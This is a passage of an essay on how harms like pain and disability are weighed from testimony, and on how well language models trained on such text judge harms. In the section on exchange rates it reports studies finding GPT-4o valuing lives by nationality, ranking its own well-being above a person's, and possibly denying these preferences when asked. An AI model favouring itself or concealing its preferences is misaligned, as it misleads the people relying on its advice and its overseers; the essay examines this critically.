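If the correct weight of a harm is the total of how bad it feels from moment to moment, then the volunteers who chose the longer trial made a mistake, and the best evidence about any harm is what people say while they are suffering it. An adviser that collected such reports could do better than someone who relied on memories of her own illness. But this standard gives no weight to what the contented girl has lost, and implies that a patient who has stopped wanting to travel has lost nothing by being unable to.

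Another standard is what people would give up to avoid a harm if they knew and vividly remembered everything relevant. This is closer to what the time trade-off is meant to measure, but nobody knows and remembers that much. A patient knows what her illness is like now but may have forgotten what it was like to be well, while a healthy person may not know what the illness is like. By this standard, researchers have to combine both groups' answers and correct each for known errors.

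If some losses are bad however people come to feel about them, patients who have adapted may underestimate how bad their condition is. The public might estimate the harm more accurately, even though they are wrong about how patients feel. Someone judging the harm would have to assess more than patients' feelings, and having had the illness would give her no special authority about the rest.

Health services usually choose between the public's values and patients' values on other grounds. According to *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes*, most national guidelines require the public's values for the sake of democratic legitimacy. Legitimacy is a reason to let the public decide, but it isn't evidence that the public's estimates are accurate. The review *Whom should we ask?* found 82 articles that argued for using either patients' or the public's values.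 *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* notes that the debate has mostly been about whose values to use, and distinguishes this from whether people should value their own health or a hypothetical state. For example, a survey could ask a large sample of the public, both ill and well, to value their own current health.

Only someone in pain can report firsthand how bad it is now. Someone who has recovered can compare the illness with health, but her memory may be faulty and her recovery may make her impatient with people who are struggling. Written reports can combine accounts from many people at different stages of an illness, and a reader who has never been ill can use them to correct errors that each patient would make alone. But the reports have to come from people who felt something, and they don't establish which standard for weighing harms is right.

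The hospital may not need an answer. Nora valued the woman's year of pain at 0.4 of a year of life and each year without a hand at 0.05, using figures from people who had lost one. Suppose that people with both hands would say 0.2, and that everyone agrees about the pain. If the man has thirty years to live, his loss is 1.5 years by Nora's figure and 6 by theirs, and both are greater than the woman's loss of 0.4. The hospital would have to decide whose values to use only if he had between two and eight years left.

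## How well AI systems trained on human testimony weigh harms

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and developers usually train it further to make it a useful chatbot. This is probably the closest thing to the hospital's adviser that anyone has built. Nora, the health economist, chose whom to ask and what to ask them, but a model learns from whatever people happened to write, including novels, insurance claims and textbooks that summarise nurses' notes.

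### What the reports would have to be like

An AI system trained on human testimony can weigh harms correctly only if the testimony varies with the harms. For example, a patient whose pain had been twice as bad would have to have described it differently. Patients weaken this connection when they exaggerate their pain to an insurer or play it down for their families. The testimony must also cover everyone whose harms the system may have to weigh. The system must be able to correct errors that people share and apply what it has learned to cases that nobody has described.

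Averaging many reports removes only some errors. Suppose the pain of a medical procedure is really 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The pain stops abruptly at its worst, so everyone who looks back on it adds 10 points. Each patient also makes a personal error. Four patients report 38, 47, 55 and 60, which average 50. Their personal errors (−12, −3, +5 and +10) cancel out, but the 10 points they all added remain.

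If personal errors are typically about 20 points, the average of *n* reports will usually be within about 20/√*n* points of 50. That is 2 points for a hundred reports and 0.2 for ten thousand, but in both cases the average is about 10 points too high.

An error like this can reverse a comparison. Suppose another pain is really 45, but it fades gradually and people remember it correctly on average. It is worse than the pain of the procedure, yet its reports average 45 and those of the procedure average 50. If personal errors follow a bell curve, a system that compares the two averages has these chances of getting the order right:

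| Reports of each pain | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 10,000 | practically none |

The system is sometimes right by luck when it has one report of each pain, but it is almost certain to be wrong when it has ten thousand, even though its averages will look very precise. To find the error, it needs evidence without the same error, such as what patients said during the procedure.

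### Those who leave no reports

Newborns cannot describe their pain, so anything an AI system reads about it is what adults have inferred. Well into the twentieth century, many doctors believed that newborns hardly felt pain. A model trained only on the medical literature of that period would presumably have reproduced this belief.

The same problem arises with animals, and people also write about them very unevenly. They write a great deal about how dogs feel, while much of what they write about hens concerns eggs. A system could learn from physiology and behaviour that a hen with a broken bone is in pain. It would have more difficulty comparing her pain with that of a farmer with a broken rib, because hens can't say what they would give up to be rid of their pain.

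People who die of a harm leave few reports, and those who survive may have had a milder version. Suppose a disease causes pain of 80 on a 100-point scale in the half of its victims who die, and pain of 40 in the half who recover and write about it. The average pain is 60, but the average in the written accounts is 40. The dead also can't report on the years of life they lost, so an AI system has to judge that loss from what other people say such years are worth.

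Human testimony doesn't cover harms that nobody has yet suffered. A system may be able to predict, as a toxicologist would, that a new gas will burn the lungs. But if the gas caused a kind of distress unlike any that people had described, the system would have no similar description to compare it with.

Even among people who do write about their lives, a system may fail to recognise unusually high or low well-being. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models understate how much well-being varies between people, though they largely preserve how it varies with social and economic position. In a hospital, a system that understates this variation will tend to overlook a patient who is coping much worse than others with the same illness.

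### Predicting sensations and feelings from text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) ask how much of a species' perception one could recover from its writing. They illustrate the question with a story about explorers who land on a planet whose inhabitants have vanished, leaving only a huge archive of text. The researchers gave three GPT models pairs of stimuli, such as two colours identified by their computer codes, and asked how similar people would find them. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples.

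The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for both loudness and colour, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and instrument timbre (0.42). The researchers had collected the human data for pitch and consonants themselves, so the models could not have read that data. On those two tasks, the best model agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other.

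So a model can learn a great deal from text about how sensations compare, as blind people do about colour. One of the models was also trained on images, but its improvement was no greater for colour than for the other senses. None of the six tasks involved pain, and all of them tested judgments of which experiences are alike, not which are worse.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words and compared the answers with those of thousands of people. One scale was valence, which measures how good or bad the thing a word stands for is. The valence ratings of GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, correlated with people's average ratings at 0.90. On valence and six other scales that do not ask about particular senses or movements, the researchers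 found no sign that GPT-4 agreed with an individual person less than people agreed with one another.

The models did less well on the senses and worst on bodily movement. The scale most relevant to pain measured how much people experience something through sensations inside the body. On this scale, GPT-4's ratings were almost as close to individual people's ratings as those were to each other, but the other three models' ratings were much further away. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) similarly found that GPT models' sensory ratings were close to people's, but not as close as people's ratings were to one another.

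These results support the view that a mind can learn from testimony alone that agony is bad. But Xu and colleagues asked what people think about each word, so agreeing with people was the same as being right. If a hospital asks which of two patients it should help, people's average answer may be mistaken, and a model that predicts it perfectly will then be mistaken too.

A newer study suggests that models may have knowledge about feelings that they don't use. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. Each model was asked for four properties or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The models mentioned emotions and inner states much less than people did, and gave many more associations with other words. The best model's pattern of answers correlated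 with the human pattern at only 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably better.

When the researchers asked the models to rate nouns on 14 scales, including emotion and morality, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. So the models could usually tell, when asked, how strongly people connect a word with emotion. Similarly, the blind participants knew the colours of fruit but did not use them to sort it. A hospital would therefore be wise to ask its adviser directly how each injury would feel to the patient, because a general question may not elicit this.

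Further training can bring a model's responses closer to people's, but the improvement may not carry over to a different kind of question. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how people experience things through their senses and movements. Before this training, the model's arrangement of English words by these features had a correlation of 0.19 with the human arrangement. The correlation rose to 0.72 after training on English ratings and to 0.58 after training on Dutch ratings.

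But when they trained the model on similar information in the form of questions and answers, its ratings improved much less, and not at all for sensations inside the body. A developer might therefore train an adviser to reproduce patients' answers to one survey and find that it judged new cases no better than before when a doctor described them in ordinary prose.

### Judging which harm is worse

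Little or no published research seems to compare how heavily models weigh pain or disability with how heavily patients do. The closest measurement is in *UtilityBench* (2026), which is about how serious different errors by a model would be. Twenty-five people and a set of language models separately judged the consequences of 1,500 such errors. The two rankings correlated at 0.71, which is clear but far from complete agreement.

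Agreement rose as the researchers pooled more judgements from either side, which they take to support pooling. Pooling does remove random error, but it would also raise agreement if the two sides shared an error. In the example of the two pains, the average of ten thousand patients' answers and the average of ten thousand answers from a model that had learned from those patients would both be close to the same wrong value, 50.

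People and models sometimes share what looks like an error. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found that both are biased towards blaming driverless cars. A test that scored models by how closely they matched people would reward this bias. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data. Most people who have written about losing a hand probably still had both, so a model's estimate of the harm may be closer to the public's than to the patients'. As their title suggests, a model could also be free of the usual human biases and still give harms the wrong weights.

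It is also easier to agree about which of two things matters more than about how much more it matters. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one group or another. Like people, the models mostly preferred saving humans to saving pets and saving more lives to saving fewer, but they tended to apply these preferences more rigidly than people do. Being too rigid may make no difference when the choice is between a person's life and a dog's, but it would matter if the choice were between a person's bruise and the dog's life.

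*A moral Turing test* reports that early versions of GPT-3.5 were, like people, less willing to endorse personal harms than impersonal ones. Psychologists often attribute this reluctance in people to horror at harming someone personally. A model can evidently learn the pattern from text, whether or not it feels any horror. So a system's human-like answers are poor evidence of how it arrived at them.

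Asking a model the same question in two ways can sometimes show that it is mistaken, even if we don't know the right answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models do not hold. If changing a label changes which patient a system would help, the system isn't weighing the patients' injuries reliably.

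Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, looked for inconsistencies in moral advice in four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In one experiment, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which a person's own interests conflicted with those of a group. In the dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. The models also tended to answer "no", which people did not, so rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit.

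A hospital that asked such a system "Should we spare the woman her pain?" and then "Should we save the man's hand?" might get "no" both times. The hospital would do better to ask which patient to help, then ask again with the patients in the opposite order.

The last experiment suggests that these biases come from chatbot training. The version of Llama 3.1 trained to be a chatbot showed them, but a version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. So these errors probably did not come from the testimony. A system can learn from excellent reports and then lose accuracy when its developers train it to give answers that people like.

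Nora made a similar check when she asked whether patients' answers about three pains fitted a single scale. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests models that estimate a person's preferences about flights, rented flats and hotel rooms. If a model's answers imply that a traveller would pay $50 more for flight A than for B, and $40 more for B than for C, they should also imply that she would pay $90 more for A than for C. The paper found that the models' answers were not consistent in this way. If the traveller's own preferences fit a single set of dollar values and the model's answers do not, at least some of those answers must be wrong about her. A model can also pass the test and still be wrong about her, because its answers may fit a consistent set of values that is not hers.

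### Exchange rates between lives

If a model's choices do fit a single scale, researchers can work out how it trades one harm against another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. They swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of position. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. On their statistical model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

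P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one occasion to another, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and the average utilities differ by 1, for example, the model chooses the better outcome about 76% of the time. The choices of larger models fitted such a scale better. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled.

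These utilities mostly reflect how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, which may differ from how much better the outcome is. Nearly everyone would choose ten dollars over nine every time, but the extra dollar hardly matters. Exchange rates partly avoid this problem, because they depend on which quantities come out equal. For *N* units of some good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers fitted the curve

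U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Suppose *a* is 1 for two countries, and *b* is 0 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Then saving 20 lives in the first country has the same utility as saving 10 in the second, since ln 20 and ln 10 + 0.69 are both about 3. The model would treat one life in the second country as worth two in the first.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It also ranked its own well-being above that of an average middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

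Nationality clearly should not affect how much a patient's life counts, so if these rates would guide the model's advice, they are a serious defect. But there is reason for caution, because the rate depends on the quantities when *a* differs between two goods. If *a* is 1 for one country and 2 for another, and *b* is 0 for both, then one life in the first country equals one life in the second, but ten lives in the second equal a hundred in the first.

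The exchange rates may also depend on the situation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries, and questions whether they are stable features of a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility-fitting method and found that, for any one country, religion or animal species, saving more lives almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. But its subtitle refers to a gap between utility and behaviour, so a model's fitted preferences may be a poor guide to what it will do.

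Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change the preferences of a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by training it to answer as an assembly of citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%. But language models simulated the citizens, using profiles from the United States census. This method should worry anyone who thinks that evidence about harms must ultimately come from people who have felt them, because the simulated citizens had felt nothing that they could report. Their answers may also have contained the errors that the training was meant to remove.

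### Do these systems really have no affect?

The hospital's adviser is defined as having no feelings. People often assume that real language models have none either. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally refused to answer a dilemma on the grounds that they had no personal feelings or moral preferences, but they chose an option when the researchers asked again. Their responses are weak evidence about whether they have feelings, because a model learns how to talk about itself from text and from its developers' training.

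Researchers can also try to identify what patterns of activity inside a model's network represent, which is called interpretability research. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way and, according to Chlapanis and colleagues, found directions in the network's activity that correspond to emotions. McClelland (2026) reports in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that Sofroniew and colleagues argue the model has many "functional emotions", which they carefully distinguish from felt emotions. Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features in Google's Gemma models that track categories such as the sensory and the social. When they strengthened one of these features, the model mentioned more properties in that category.

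A novelist has to represent fear to write about a frightened character, but she may be calm herself. Similarly, a pattern in a model that corresponds to fear could be just part of how the model represents the concept. It would be more like an emotion if it did some of what fear does in people, such as directing attention to a threat and changing their choices. Even then it might not be felt, and philosophers in this dispute hold that affect has to be felt.

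McClelland proposes that researchers investigate valence and set consciousness aside. He is concerned with whether we might wrong AI systems, not with how well they judge, and he assumes that a system has moral standing if and only if it is sentient. He thinks we have no good way of telling whether an AI system is conscious, but we may be able to tell whether it has states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious. In the same way, he says, we can conclude that sharks don't experience colour without first deciding whether they are conscious, because they lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart.

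McClelland cites some evidence of unconscious emotions, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. Even someone who thinks valence has to be felt, like the neuroscientist Mark Solms, can look for states that would have valence if they were conscious. A system without such states is not sentient, whether or not it is conscious, while a system that has them might be sentient.

McClelland mentions several studies that look for evidence of valenced states in models' choices. Keeling and colleagues found that some models would make trade-offs when told that certain options came with pain or pleasure. Ensign and colleagues let models leave conversations and found patterns in which ones they left. McClelland does not think these results settle whether models have valenced states, because a model may have learned from its training data to respond as though it had them, or it may be playing a character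 whose preferences are not its own. It is also unclear what valence would be in a system without a body, since the body seems to play a large part in human joy and anger.

What an adviser can know depends largely on why feeling is thought to matter. If people learn that pain is bad by being acquainted with how it feels, as Lee and Kahane suggest, unfelt valence would not help the adviser. But Johnston also thinks that a chess master's interest in the game directs his attention to what matters on the board, and an unfelt state might direct attention in the same way. A system that kept returning to the patient's sleeplessness, whatever else was in her notes, might weigh her pain better than one that had the same information but did not use it.

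### Would a sentient adviser judge better?

Some people who write about AI safety think that a system that could suffer would judge harms better, because it would know from experience why suffering is bad. Véliz's account of moral understanding supports this view, while Semler's suggests that sentience is unnecessary. Others worry that a sentient system would put its own suffering first, as most animals do. Both groups could be right, since a sentient system might understand others' pain better but weigh it less impartially.

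However, a system could favour itself without being sentient. GPT-4o's choices implied that its own well-being mattered more than that of many people, but nothing in the experiment shows that it felt anything. Making sure that a system has no feelings is therefore not enough to make it impartial. A system that feels nothing is mistaken if it favours itself, because it has no suffering to prevent. A sentient system would have real interests, so it would be correct to give them some weight. If a million copies were running at once, that weight could be very large, and it would be difficult to tell whether the system was exaggerating it.

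Feeling more does not always improve people's judgement, since present pain may distort how they compare harms and past hardship can make them less sympathetic. A developer might therefore try to let a system feel only while it is learning, then turn this capacity off before it gives advice. People who injure the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults seem to manage better than those injured as children, which is some evidence that this could work. But those adults had felt things for decades among other people, and nobody knows what a short period of artificial suffering would teach a machine.

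Another idea is to give a system only pleasant and mildly unpleasant experiences, so that it would not suffer much. But if one has to feel something to know how bad it is, such a system would know how bad discomfort is and still have to rely on testimony about agony. If feeling discomfort is enough for it to understand what patients say about agony, people who want the system to be sentient have to explain why it needs to feel even discomfort.

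McClelland thinks the most promising policy is to avoid building systems with valenced states. He acknowledges that the policy would have a drawback if advanced AI turned out to need such states, but he thinks critics should have to show that it does. Someone who holds that only a sentient adviser could weigh harms well is claiming that AI needs valenced states for that task. They could try to support this by comparing systems that differ as little as possible except in whether they have those states. If the systems with them predicted patients' reports of unfamiliar pains more accurately, that would be evidence that valence helps. It would not show that the valence had to be felt, and if it was felt, the experiment would have made some of the systems suffer.
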